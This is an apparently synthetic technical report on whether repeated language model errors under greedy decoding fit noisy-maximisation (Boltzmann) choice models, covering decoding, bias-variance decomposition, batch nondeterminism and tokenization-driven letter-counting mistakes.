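# Separating systematic bias from random noise in deterministic language model errors

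## Background: greedy decoding and the noisy-maximisation model

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a question, it produces an answer one small piece at a time, usually choosing each piece partly by chance, so the same question can receive different answers. Some wrong answers recur every time, even after the operator turns off the randomness. Researchers who measure what these programs can do, or what they aim at, often describe mistakes with a formula from psychology and economics that makes the best option the most likely choice and treats every departure from it as a random slip. The formula suits errors that come and go, but it is much less clear what it means for an error that recurs every time. Stating this problem exactly requires knowing how a language model gets from a question to an answer and how the formula converts the value of an option into the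 probability of choosing it.

### How a language model produces an answer

Before a language model processes a question, a tokenizer splits the text into tokens and replaces each one with an identification number. A token may be a whole word, part of a word, a punctuation mark, a space or a fragment of a few bytes. The full list of tokens, called the vocabulary, is fixed and usually has tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. The program writes an answer by picking one token, appending it to the text so far, and repeating the process with the longer text. Each step has a finite number of options, but the number of possible continuations grows quickly with length. In *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI systems vary from run to run, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ different continuations of only 20 tokens.

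Within one step, the network first condenses all the text so far into a list of numbers, the vector h. Every token i in the vocabulary has a learned vector wᵢ of its own and a constant bᵢ. The program multiplies the two vectors entry by entry, adds up the products and adds the constant:

zᵢ = wᵢ · h + bᵢ

The result zᵢ is the token's logit, a raw score for how well that token would continue the text. After training, wᵢ and bᵢ no longer change, but h depends on the text, which is why the same token can score high after one sentence and low after another. Logits may be negative and do not add up to anything in particular. A function called the softmax turns them into probabilities:

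pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The denominator sums over the whole vocabulary so that the probabilities add up to one. T is the temperature, which the operator sets.

Hydari and Iqbal work through a toy case in which a customer-service assistant has read the words "refund order please" and has only four possible next tokens, with logits 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At temperature 1 the four exponentials are 12.182, 3.857, 2.718 and 0.368. They sum to 19.125, and the first token gets 12.182 / 19.125, or 0.637. The same four logits give quite different probabilities at other temperatures:

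| Temperature | Look up order (2.5) | Escalate case (1.35) | Ask for clarification (1.0) | Deny request (−1.0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 |
| 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Lowering the temperature widens the gaps between the logits. The first token is about 3 times as likely as the second at temperature 1 and about 10 times as likely at 0.5. At 0.1 the ratio would be close to 99,000. The formula cannot produce the last row of the table because it would have to divide by zero. Software that accepts a temperature of zero instead takes the token with the highest logit, which is called greedy decoding. If two tokens tie for the highest logit, a fixed rule chooses between them, typically by taking the one with the lower identification number.

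At any temperature above zero, the program usually samples. It draws a number between 0 and 1 and selects the option whose range contains that number. In the toy case at temperature 1, a draw below 0.637 selects "look up order", a draw between 0.637 and 0.839 selects "escalate case", and so on up to 1. Many systems first discard the least likely tokens and share out their probability among the rest. The draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm whose output looks random but repeats exactly when restarted from the same state. Sampling is the only step where chance enters by design. Everything before it is arithmetic, so Hydari and Iqbal call it imprecise to say that a language model is inherently random. The same model, run greedily on the same text with the same settings, gives the same answer, except in rare cases where tiny numerical differences between machines or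 runs change which of two nearly tied tokens ranks first.

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step, which makes its output repeatable but does not necessarily produce the most probable answer. Suppose an answer can begin with token X, with probability 0.6, or token Y, with probability 0.4. X leads to two different answers with almost equal chances, and Y leads to only one. Greedy decoding starts with X and ends at an answer whose overall probability is barely above 0.3. The answer that starts with Y has a probability of 0.4, so it would appear most often if the model answered many times with sampling switched on.

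Resampling means asking a model the same question several times with random token choice switched on, and it is the usual way to measure how much its answers vary. Foster (2026) used it in *Do Language Models Mix?* to study a two-player game in which one player wins by matching the other's choice and the other wins by avoiding a match. He wrote 12 versions of each prompt, changing the letters that named the actions and the order in which they were listed, and collected 40 replies per version from each of three models that he could run on his own hardware. Each reply came from a new conversation so that earlier answers could not influence later ones.

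The replies varied little, even though they were sampled. Foster ran Gemma 4 31B, a Google model, at temperature 1 and let it write out its reasoning before choosing. In 65 of 72 versions of the game with the larger prizes, it made the same choice in all 40 replies. In a version where the payoffs gave no reason to prefer either action, all 1,440 replies chose whichever action the prompt listed first. Each action came first in half of the prompts, so the model chose each one half the time overall, as a fair coin would on average, even though its choice never varied on any single prompt. Sampling makes variation possible, but if the probabilities are lopsided enough, the model will give the same answer at temperature 1 as at temperature 0.

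Greedy decoding is also not always available. Foster found that some commercial providers do not let outside users set the temperature and apply a default instead. Outside researchers cannot set the temperature of those models to zero, but they can resample and examine the spread of the answers.

### Choice as noisy maximisation

The second piece of machinery is older than language models and has nothing to do with text. A noisy-maximisation model describes somebody who tends to choose better options more often and who departs from the best option only at random. Its standard version is the Boltzmann model, named after a distribution in physics of the same shape:

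P(a) = exp(β U(a)) / Σ_b exp(β U(b))

P(a) is the probability of choosing option a, U(a) is the value of that option to the chooser, and the sum runs over all options b. Some papers write the rationality parameter β as λ. At β = 0, the values have no effect and every option is equally likely. As β grows, probability concentrates on the best option, and in the limit the chooser never makes a mistake.

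With two options, only the difference in value matters. If the better one is worth Δ more, the formula reduces to

P(better) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β Δ))

If a question has one right answer worth 1 and one wrong answer worth 0, the chooser picks the right answer 50% of the time at β = 0, 73% at β = 1, 88% at β = 2 and 98% at β = 4. If the difference between the two values shrinks from 1 to 0.1, the chooser is right only 60% of the time at β = 4.

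*Decision Aggregation under Quantal Response* (Huang, Xia and Kong, 2026) illustrates the behaviour with two fictional stock-market advisers, Mia, whose β is infinite, and John, whose β is 2.5. A correct call earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1. Both advisers have information against buying, so Mia never buys. John still buys about 27% of the time when the information is weak and buying has an expected value of −0.2, but less than 1% of the time when the information is decisive and buying has an expected value of −1.

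A value of β means little without the scale of the payoffs. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), which fits β to language models' play in games, notes that multiplying all payoffs by some factor divides the fitted β by the same factor. *Test-Time Compute Games* (2026) reports that earlier behavioural studies put people's β between 4 and 16 when utilities run from 0 to 1. In its own setting, users gain around half a US cent from an answer, and on that scale the same range becomes 800 to 3,200.

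The formula has origins in several fields. Psychologists needed something like it for perception experiments. Subjects judging which of two lights is brighter seldom err when the difference is large and come close to guessing when it is small. In 1959 R. Duncan Luce derived from simple axioms a rule in which each option has a positive weight and the chance of choosing it is its share of the total weight. Setting the weight to exp(β U) gives the Boltzmann model. The two-option case is also named after the psychologist Roger Shepard, alongside Luce and the statistician Ralph Bradley. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995) brought the idea into game theory in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, which defined an equilibrium among players who all choose noisily and expect the others to do so too. They fitted it to data from various laboratory experiments.

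*Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2005) describes a chooser who starts from the true value of each option, adds a random shock to each value, and picks the option with the highest total. If the shocks are independent and follow the extreme-value distribution, a bell-like curve, the result is exactly the Boltzmann formula, with 1/β as the size of the shocks. The maximising is therefore flawless in this account, and all error comes from the shocks. The paper leaves rather open what the shocks represent. In the perception experiments, they are slips that may lead the same person to answer differently when the same stimulus returns. Elsewhere, as Goeree and colleagues note, they may represent unmeasured differences between people in envy or taste for risk.

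The Boltzmann formula has the same form as the softmax, with U in place of the logit and β in place of 1/T, and some researchers, including Huang and colleagues, interpret a language model's temperature as its degree of irrationality. But a logit is a score that the network computes for a token, while U is an option's worth by some standard outside the formula. The operator sets T, whereas an observer usually has to estimate or assume β.

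AI researchers adopted the model to infer goals from choices. Inverse reinforcement learning, the field that does this, began by assuming that the observed person or machine acts optimally. Under that assumption, a single mistake rules out the true goal, because nobody pursuing that goal perfectly would have made it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) identifies the assumption as a weakness of the classical method, and says that models with random choice were meant to relax it. The Boltzmann formula gives every option some probability, however small, so an occasional mistake makes a goal less credible without ruling it out. According to Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, several research groups arrived at the formula at about the same time and for different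 reasons.

The noisy-maximisation model has two uses, depending on which part of the formula the evaluator already knows. If the values are known, as on a test where the right answer scores 1 and the wrong ones 0, the evaluator can infer β from the choices and use it as a measure of competence. A language model that answers 88 of 100 two-option questions correctly has a β of about 2. On four-option questions, the same 88% corresponds to a β of about 3.1, because each question has more wrong answers. If the evaluator fixes β in advance, they can infer the values, and therefore the goal, from the choices.

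Both uses have reached language models. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates a λ for each of its models and interprets it as sensitivity to incentives. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, inferred values instead. They had gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, move through a small grid to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal, and recorded 3,194 decisions at temperature 0.7. They then fitted the state values that made the observed moves most probable under a Boltzmann model with β = 1. The fitted values predicted 45% of the moves in states held back from the fitting, compared with 25% for random guessing among four directions. The fit captured a real signal, but it cannot by itself show whether the moves it failed to predict, more than half of the total, were noise.

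### Four premises

Anyone who fits a single Boltzmann model to repeated answers makes four assumptions, which are easy to overlook because the formula is compact.

1. The best option is the most likely one. Goeree and colleagues make this an axiom, which they call monotonicity: an option with a higher expected payoff gets chosen more often than one with a lower payoff. It does not follow from the idea of random shocks alone. If one option's shocks vary far more widely than the others', a poor option can win more often than a better one. In 2005 they knew of no systematic evidence that anyone chose in this way.

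2. Costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. John the stock adviser buys against weak evidence fairly often and against decisive evidence almost never. Some economists had worked with a different kind of error, a "tremble" of the hand that strikes with the same probability whatever is at stake. The Boltzmann model has no room for trembles of that kind, since the chance of each mistake depends on its price.

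3. Repetitions are independent. When the same question comes round again, the chooser's noise starts afresh, and the earlier answer carries no information about the next one beyond what the probabilities already contain. Huang and colleagues make this assumption openly for language models and treat several responses to one input as independently and identically generated. It is a separate matter from the independence of the shocks across options, which produces the formula in the first place. Independence across repetitions licenses the evaluator to multiply the probabilities of a hundred answers together and count them as a hundred pieces of evidence.

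4. One β covers all questions. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes this as standard practice in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training method that fits a reward function to people's choices between pairs of model outputs: β is a fixed number for the overall noisiness of the feedback. Ghosal and colleagues found that earlier work often left β out, which amounts to setting it to 1, or chose one value by rule of thumb. They argued for estimating a separate β for each type of feedback, such as demonstrations and comparisons, which loosens the premise while still giving one number to all the questions within a type.

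This report tests these premises on three language model failures. A model may miscount the letters in a word and give the same wrong number every time it is asked. A model that has learned in training that A is B may be unable to say who or what B is, a failure known as the reversal curse. A model may also interpret a question in the same unintended sense each time.

Imagining a fresh random shock each time the question is asked does not help in any of these cases. Greedy decoding involves no random draw, so the same wrong answer returns in ten runs out of ten. The Boltzmann model cannot produce that pattern at any β ≥ 0, because with two options its highest possible error rate is one half, reached only when the chooser ignores value altogether. An evaluator could still use the word "noise" for something else, such as the differences between questions, much as economists let the shocks stand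 for differences between people. Whether that fixes the model or merely renames the error depends on what it means to call an error noise when nothing in the decoding is random, and the formula does not settle this.

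## What makes an error systematic or random

Whether an error is systematic or random depends on the set of repetitions being considered. The systematic part, or bias, remains after averaging over the set, while the random part, or variance, changes from one repetition to the next. Two people can therefore disagree about whether a mistake is noise and both be right, if they have different sets in mind. An evaluator has to decide what varies between repetitions and what stays the same before asking whether a language model's recurring error fits the Boltzmann model.

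### Four sets of repetitions

Resamples of a single prompt form the narrowest set in common use, since only the random choice of tokens varies. If every resample gives the same wrong answer, the answer has no variance in this set, so the error is all bias.

Rewordings of the question form a wider set, and widening the set can turn a systematic error into a random one. Suppose a model answers a two-option question that has a right answer by picking whichever option comes first, as Gemma did in Foster's game. The model is wrong in every resample when the wrong option comes first and right in every resample when the evaluator swaps the options, so over both orders together it is wrong half the time. Anyone who knows the order of the options can predict the answer, but the error is still random relative to the wider set, because variance measures how much the answer changes within the set, whatever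 causes the change.

Some errors persist when a prompt is reworded. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) takes serious medical mistakes validated by clinicians and measures how often models repeat them when the same clinical situation is presented in superficially different forms. Across 440 model-concept pairs, greater consistency in applying a concept was associated with more repeated mistakes, after adjustment for medical knowledge. Most of the variation behind this estimate was between models, so it is more useful for identifying which models repeat mistakes than which mistakes will persist.

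The evaluator can also treat different questions of the same type as the repetitions. Suppose a model is asked for the dates of twenty obscure treaties and always gives the same wrong year for each one. Ten of the dates are ten years too early and ten are ten years too late. For any one treaty, resampling shows a bias of ten years and no variance. Across all twenty, the errors average to zero, so all of the error is variance. Economists do something similar when they use random shocks to represent unmeasured differences between people. Treating the errors as random is a legitimate way to describe average performance, but it does not predict that the model will repeat the same wrong year when asked about one treaty twice.

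Statistics textbooks usually define bias and variance across retrained copies of a model. In this classical setting, as Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Hot Mess of AI*, the researcher retrains the model with different random seeds or samples of data and averages over the results. Their own study of how AI systems fail keeps one model fixed and averages over its sampled outputs and, on some tests, over the worked examples in the prompt. An error that one model picked up by an accident of training, such as the order of its training data, is variance in the classical sense and bias in theirs.

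Retraining a large model many times is expensive, so most of the available evidence compares different models. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected questions on which Qwen2.5-14B gave the same wrong answer in every sample. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of them, so most of these errors are fixed for one model but vary between models. Retrained copies of one model might agree far more often than these two models, which differ in size, maker and training data. Tan and colleagues leave the causes open but suggest common misconceptions in the training data, which a retrained copy would presumably pick up again, and biases from the supervised phase of training.

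*Noise* (2021), a book by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, makes a related distinction about unwanted variability in people's professional judgement. Suppose several judges would give the same offender different sentences. Part of the difference is occasion noise, meaning that the same judge might decide differently on another day because of mood or tiredness. Another part is stable pattern noise, meaning that one judge is unusually hard on a certain kind of offender every time, while a colleague is hard on a different kind. In language models, variation between resamples corresponds to occasion noise, and an error that one model makes every time but other models do not corresponds to stable pattern noise.

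Kahneman and his co-authors count both as noise because their set is the whole court, where the assignment of a judge is something of a lottery. For a defendant who already knows which judge will hear the case, the judge's stable pattern is a bias. Likewise, for anyone who uses a single language model, that model's stable pattern is a bias.

### Bias and variance on one question

For a single question, the split has an exact formula. Let y be a list with a 1 for the correct answer and a 0 for every other possible answer. Each repetition produces a list a of the same form, with a 1 for the answer that the model gave. Averaging a over the set of repetitions gives p, the model's answer distribution. Writing |v|² for the sum of the squared entries of a list v, the expected squared error is

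E|y − a|² = |y − p|² + (1 − |p|²)

The first term is the squared bias, which measures how far the average answer is from the correct one. The second is the variance, the average squared distance between the individual answers and their average. It reduces to 1 − |p|² because every a contains a single 1, so |a|² is always 1. Hägele and colleagues give several decompositions, and this formula is a special case of the one for the Brier score, which measures error in probability forecasts. The formula assumes that the answer key is correct.

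A wrong answer has a squared error of 2 and a right one has 0, so the total is always twice the error rate. The table applies the formula to three questions with two options each. The last column rests on the assumption that the answer is a single token, so greedy decoding returns the more probable option.

| Wrong when resampled | Bias | Variance | Total | Greedy decoding (bias + variance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
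| 49% | 0.480 | 0.500 | 0.98 | 0 + 0 |
| 51% | 0.520 | 0.500 | 1.02 | 2 + 0 |
| 95% | 1.805 | 0.095 | 1.90 | 2 + 0 |

The model is close to guessing on the first two questions and strongly prefers the wrong answer on the third. With greedy decoding, however, it gives the wrong answer to both the second and third questions in all ten runs, so its near-guess on the second looks like a firm mistake. It answers the first question correctly in all ten runs, even though that question hardly differs from the second.

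An error that repeats under greedy decoding may come from a near-tie between candidate tokens that is resolved the same way each time. The error is systematic relative to a set of greedy runs, but those runs all repeat one computation, so they don't establish bias relative to resamples. Similarly, if an evaluator samples at temperature 1 but restarts the random number generator from the same state each time, ten runs return the same draw ten times, and the repetition adds no evidence of a systematic error.

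With two options, the Boltzmann model allows an error rate of at most one half. The question with a 95% error rate is far above that limit. The question with a 51% error rate is barely above it, and a few dozen resamples would not be enough to distinguish it from a guess at β = 0. Under greedy decoding, an evaluator sees the same ten wrong answers in both cases.

With longer answers, greedy decoding can produce the same answer every time without it being the modal answer, the one the model gives most often when resampled. This happened in the earlier example with tokens X and Y. If the modal answer in that example is correct, the model is still wrong in every greedy run.

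Even with the set of repetitions fixed, the result depends on the choice of formula. Another decomposition that Hägele and colleagues describe sets the bias to 1 if the modal answer is wrong and to 0 if it is right. The 51% and 95% questions then both have a bias of 1. The formula subtracts their variances, 0.49 and 0.05, from the bias, because with two options every departure from a wrong modal answer is a correct answer. Since the formula adds the variance on some questions and subtracts it on others, the two terms cannot be averaged separately over a whole test. The squared version avoids this problem and also distinguishes the near-tie from the firm preference.

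On a two-option question, error-incoherence in the squared version, which is variance's share of the total, adds no information beyond the accuracy. If the error rate is e, the bias is 2e² and the variance is 2e(1 − e), so the share is always 1 − e. Error-incoherence becomes informative when several wrong answers are possible.

### Stable failures and self-consistent errors

When a question has more than two possible answers, a model can get it wrong every time without repeating the same wrong answer. A model that names the same wrong author whenever it is asked who wrote a certain novel is making a self-consistent error. If it is asked who edited an obscure journal in 1931 and names a different wrong person each time, the failure is stable but the error is not self-consistent.

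Accuracy is zero on both questions, but the error divides differently between bias and variance. When the model always names the same wrong author, the bias is 2 and the variance is 0. If it spreads its replies evenly over sixteen wrong editors, the bias is 1 + 1/16, or 1.06, and the variance is 1 − 1/16, or 0.94. The bias on a stable failure never drops below 1, half of the total, however widely the wrong answers scatter, because the average answer gives the correct one no weight. Scattered answers are roughly what one would expect from a model that can produce the right kind of answer but picks at random within that kind. A single recurring wrong answer needs a more specific explanation, since something in the model or the question must favour it over the other wrong answers.

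Tan and colleagues devised a test for self-consistent errors. They took a model's greedy answer to a question and, if it was wrong, sampled 15 more answers at temperature 0.5. A second language model checked whether each pair of answers entailed each other, so that differences in phrasing would not count. They labelled the error self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing, and inconsistent otherwise. Their inconsistent errors include both questions the model consistently gets wrong with varying answers and questions it sometimes gets right. An evaluator of competence would want to separate these two groups.

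Getting the same answer in 15 samples cannot prove that the model will always give it, and the temperature affects how many errors pass this test. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model gives a one-token answer 80% of the time and a single alternative the other 20%. The chance of getting the first answer in all 15 samples is about 4%. At temperature 0.5, that answer's probability rises to 94%, and the chance of getting it 15 times in a row rises to about 40%. The description "the same answer on every resample" is therefore incomplete without the temperature and the number of samples.

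### Why greedy answers sometimes change

Repeated greedy runs sometimes differ for reasons unrelated to sampling, although this section has so far assumed that they match exactly. Computers store numbers with a limited number of significant digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the sum. In an extreme example from Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while cancelling the two large numbers first gives 0.1. Computing a logit takes many additions, so a different order can shift it slightly.

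The order of addition changes because of batching. To save time, a server processes requests from many users together, and its software chooses how to split up the sums according to the number of requests, which varies with traffic. Given exactly the same requests, the server would always do the same thing, but an individual user neither controls nor sees the other requests. Thinking Machines Lab rejects the common explanation that the order changes because a graphics processor works on many parts of a sum at once and the parts finish in an unpredictable order. Repeating one matrix multiplication a thousand times on such a processor gives exactly the same bits each time, and the operations that turn a prompt into logits do not normally depend on which part finishes first.

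Whether an error is systematic or random depends on which repetitions are considered. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran each text twice alone and once in a batch. The two solo runs always produced the same tokens, but the batched run sometimes differed. Batches of 16, 32 and 64 all gave the same statistics, so the paper describes the disturbance as a small set of arithmetic paths rather than as noise. The disturbance is constant across repetitions at a fixed batch size but random across a day's traffic, where batch sizes vary.

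The disturbance is small, so it can only change a greedy choice when two tokens are nearly tied. Using a small Qwen model with 16-bit numbers, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty compared solo runs with batches of 32 at 32,640 points where the model chose a token. The choice changed at 62 points, all of them among the 1,405 where the two highest logits were within 0.05 of each other. In the table above, the logit gap for the 51% question is ln(0.51/0.49), or 0.04, which is within that range. The gap for the 95% question is 2.94. Batching could therefore plausibly flip the answer to the 51% question, but not the error on the 95% question.

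The vulnerable range depends on the number format. The test with the 62 flips used float16. Many models run in bfloat16, which also has 16 bits but uses fewer of them for significant digits. In a separate comparison on a single processor, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty counted 45 flips in float16, 320 in bfloat16 and none with 32-bit numbers. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports one such flip between two bfloat16 runs on the same question. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, "know" had 46.64% and "have" 46.65%.

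One changed token alters the model's input at the next step, so two replies to the same prompt can drift far apart. Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and received 80 different replies. All were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are correct, and typically the text changes much more often than the answer does.

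*Exact on Paper* (Rane, 2026) measured both by running a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 3,380 questions in mathematics, general knowledge and programming, and restarting the software or shuffling the order of the requests between runs. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) compared runs with and without prefix caching, in which the server reuses earlier computation on text that several requests share. Verma tested three models, each on five sets of 200 school mathematics problems.

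| Change between greedy runs | Texts that changed | Effect on marked answers |
|---|---|---|
| Restart (Rane) | 24.6% | 1.4% changed between right and wrong |
| Different order of requests (Rane) | 29.0% | 1.7% changed between right and wrong |
| Prefix caching on or off (Verma) | 34–47% | 1.1–2.0% went from right to wrong |

Overall accuracy hardly changed in any of these comparisons, because about as many answers improved as got worse. In one of Rane's examples, three runs correctly answered 26 to a word problem. With prefix caching turned on, the model added one word about halfway through the text and answered 13. The changes were most common in long mathematical derivations, which have many chances for a near-tie, and rare on multiple-choice questions with short answers. About 70% of the flips came from the 10% of questions with the smallest gaps between the top two tokens.

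Larger effects appear on small tests with long answers. Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which reasons at length before answering, the score on a 2024 mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 setups, or about three of the competition's 30 problems. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the same model's standard deviation was 1.04 points. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites work by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy changed by double-digit percentages between repeated runs at temperature zero.

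Some systems do not vary. In an audit of clinical AI agents, *Instability Floors* (2026) found that setting the temperature to zero removed all measured instability in three of four locally run models. The fourth kept an instability of 0.027, and a model on a commercial server kept 0.023. A test can also make a model look stable when it is not. In one model that Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tested, batching showed no effect on texts of 512 tokens but disturbed more than half of all steps on texts of 256 tokens.

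The most complete remedy is to make the order of additions independent of the batch. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the three kinds of operation that involve long sums so that each request's additions happen in the same order regardless of how many other requests are in the batch. With these batch-invariant operations, all 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical. Rane obtained the same text on all 3,380 questions after restarts and after shuffling. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a widely used program for running models, adopted the approach.

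This method is slower, though estimates of the slowdown differ. In Thinking Machines Lab's demonstration, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 55, or 42 with a better implementation of one operation. On Rane's single processor, the slowdown was only about 4%. Another option, which Yuan and colleagues recommend for single greedy runs, is to use 32-bit arithmetic. The order of the additions still affects the result, but the differences are so small that they seldom change a token.

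Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty instead changed the model, using extra training that penalised small gaps between its two highest logits. This reduced flips by 35% but lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 points. The penalty strengthens the model's preference for whichever token is already ahead, right or wrong. If that token begins a wrong answer, the training can turn a near-tie into a consistent error, converting variance into bias.

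Batch-invariant arithmetic makes the model's greedy choices perfectly repeatable without changing the probabilities the model assigns to answers. The question with 51% probability on the wrong answer then gets that same wrong answer on every run, regardless of server traffic, just as the 95% question does. To tell whether such an error is systematic or random, an evaluator has to turn sampling back on.

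## Letter counting and other errors caused by tokenization

When users asked how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry", many language models answered two instead of three. This mistake is a good test of the noisy-maximisation model because the question has one right answer, the answer fits in a single token, and the usual explanation does not involve chance. According to this explanation, the models miscount because the tokenizer replaces the letters with numbers before the network processes the question.

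### How the letters disappear

Most current tokenizers use byte-pair encoding. Before the language model is trained, a program splits a large body of text into single bytes, merges the most common pair of neighbouring units into a new unit, and adds it to the vocabulary. It repeats this step until the vocabulary is full, by which time many common letter groups and whole words are single units. The tokenizer later applies the same merges in the same order to the words a user types. One widely used tokenizer splits "strawberry" into *str*, *aw* and *berry*.

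The network receives only the tokens' ID numbers and looks up a learned vector for each one. The ID for *berry* doesn't show that the token has five letters or that two of them are r's, so the model has to rely on what it learned about spelling in training. Training text teaches spelling only indirectly, for example where somebody has spelled a word out or where a related word is split into different tokens.

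Tokenization does not necessarily remove the information needed to count letters. Boman (2026) points out in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference* that the number of r's in a word is the sum of the r's in its tokens, here 1 + 0 + 2. The vocabulary is finite, so a model could in principle store a letter count for every token and add up the counts it needs. If the stored count for *berry* is one instead of two, the total is two instead of three.

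This kind of mistake recurs because the model's stored knowledge does not change between runs and the tokenizer always splits the same prompt into the same tokens. In a different prompt, the word may split differently because of a capital letter or a preceding space.

*Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) supports the idea that models lack spelling information. It compares an ordinary model with one whose token vectors also encode each token's letters and their positions. The ordinary model counted two r's in "strawberry", while the modified one correctly counted three. Across a larger set of words, the change improved letter counting by 14.8%. However, neither model could write a word backwards, and both usually gave the normal spelling instead.

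Other models seem to encode the right count internally but still give the wrong one. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) tested open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on 10,000 prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is", with the correct answers split equally among one, two and three. Each model's answer was its most probable next token. Most models scored close to the 33% expected from guessing. But a simple classifier, trained to predict the count from the network's internal activity at the last token of the word, was right more than 80% of the time in most layers on words it had not seen in training.

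Near the end of the network, the probability of the correct count fell relative to that of the answer the model eventually gave. In Qwen2.5-3B, the final layer raised the probability of the model's most probable wrong answer by about 30%. A classifier can extract information that the network never uses, so its success does not prove that the model had computed the answer. Datta and colleagues also copied internal activity from one run into another and found a component in the last layer of Qwen2.5-3B that weakened the model's preference for the correct count. This is more direct evidence of interference, but only for small models answering in one step.

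The models got low scores in two different ways. Qwen and Gemma models answered "1" to nearly everything, so they were right whenever the correct count was one. Llama models answered one, two and three almost equally often. Across all the words, Llama's errors look like random guesses, but the greedy answer for any single word is fixed. The spread across words does not show whether the answer for one word would vary if the model were resampled.

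### Changing the token boundaries

If tokenization causes miscounts, separating the letters should reduce them. Zhang, Cao and You tested this on GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (2024). They generated random strings of a's and b's, 1,000 for each range of lengths, and wrote each string in four ways. In a plain string, the tokenizer merges neighbouring letters. When spaces or commas separate the letters, they fall in different tokens, but the tokenizer often merges each letter with its delimiter. Putting quotation marks around each letter, with commas in between, gives every letter its own token.

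The table shows how often the models counted the a's correctly, first in strings of 10 to 20 letters and then in strings of 30 to 40. "Step by step" means the prompt included an instruction to write down a running count.

| Format of the string | GPT-4o mini, direct answer | GPT-4o mini, step by step | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 30.1% / 6.4% | 45.7% / 2.0% | 86.3% / 50.6% |
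| Spaces | 46.2% / 7.5% | 58.4% / 10.9% | 90.6% / 76.1% |
| Commas | 56.0% / 10.2% | 55.4% / 28.1% | 94.9% / 91.4% |
| Quotation marks and commas | 50.7% / 7.9% | 96.8% / 56.1% | 93.0% / 87.3% |

Separating the letters made a large difference when GPT-4o mini counted step by step but almost none when it had to answer directly about a long string, so tokenization cannot be the only obstacle. Zhang and colleagues attribute the remaining difficulty to the network's fixed number of layers, which limits how many counting steps it can perform before it must produce a token. Writing the running count into the text removes that limit, but it does not help when tokens hide the individual letters. On long strings without separated letters, GPT-4o mini did worse counting step by step than answering directly.

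When GPT-4o mini miscounted the a's in long plain strings, its count was always too low. When the letters were separated, some of its wrong counts were too high. There is no obvious reason for random errors to go only one way, but a model that misses letters inside a token such as *abaa* will tend to undercount.

Adding commas and quotation marks changes the text as well as the token boundaries, which is a weakness of the experiment. Boman recommends describing such delimiters as aids to representation rather than as a different tokenization of the same input. The separated strings are also longer, which may be why Claude did slightly worse with quotation marks than with commas alone.

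A cleaner method keeps the text the same but splits it into a different valid sequence of tokens, such as one token per letter. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) requires every alternative sequence to decode to the same string, so any change in the output must come from the split. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and Ahia (2025) tested such splits on models that had never seen them in training. With one token per character, instruction-tuned models kept 90.8% of their usual performance across 20 benchmarks. On string manipulation and code understanding, the unfamiliar split improved results by up to 14%. This is better evidence than the delimiter experiment that token boundaries matter for work with letters, although the gain is much smaller than the largest ones in the table.

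### Do token properties predict the mistakes?

Uzan and Pinter (2026), in *CharBench*, looked for the effect without altering the input. They took 175,000 strings of 4 to 10 characters from ordinary text and asked seven models four kinds of question: how often a given letter occurs, how many different letters there are, and where a given letter first and last appears. They set the temperature to zero and told the models to answer with only a number, which ruled out spelling the word first. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-3.5 Turbo, DeepSeek-V3, two Llama models and Mistral-7B.

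Uzan and Pinter then calculated how strongly each property of a word correlated with the models' accuracy. A negative correlation means that accuracy falls as the property increases. The correlations in the table are averages over the seven models.

| | Count a letter | Count different letters | Find first position | Find last position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 77.3% | 48.0% | 43.6% | 32.4% |
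| GPT-4o accuracy | 89.5% | 65.5% | 64.7% | 63.1% |
| Word length | −0.21 | −0.38 | −0.19 | −0.19 |
| Correct answer | −0.31 | −0.23 | −0.31 | 0.07 |
| Number of tokens | −0.05 | −0.14 | 0.00 | −0.04 |
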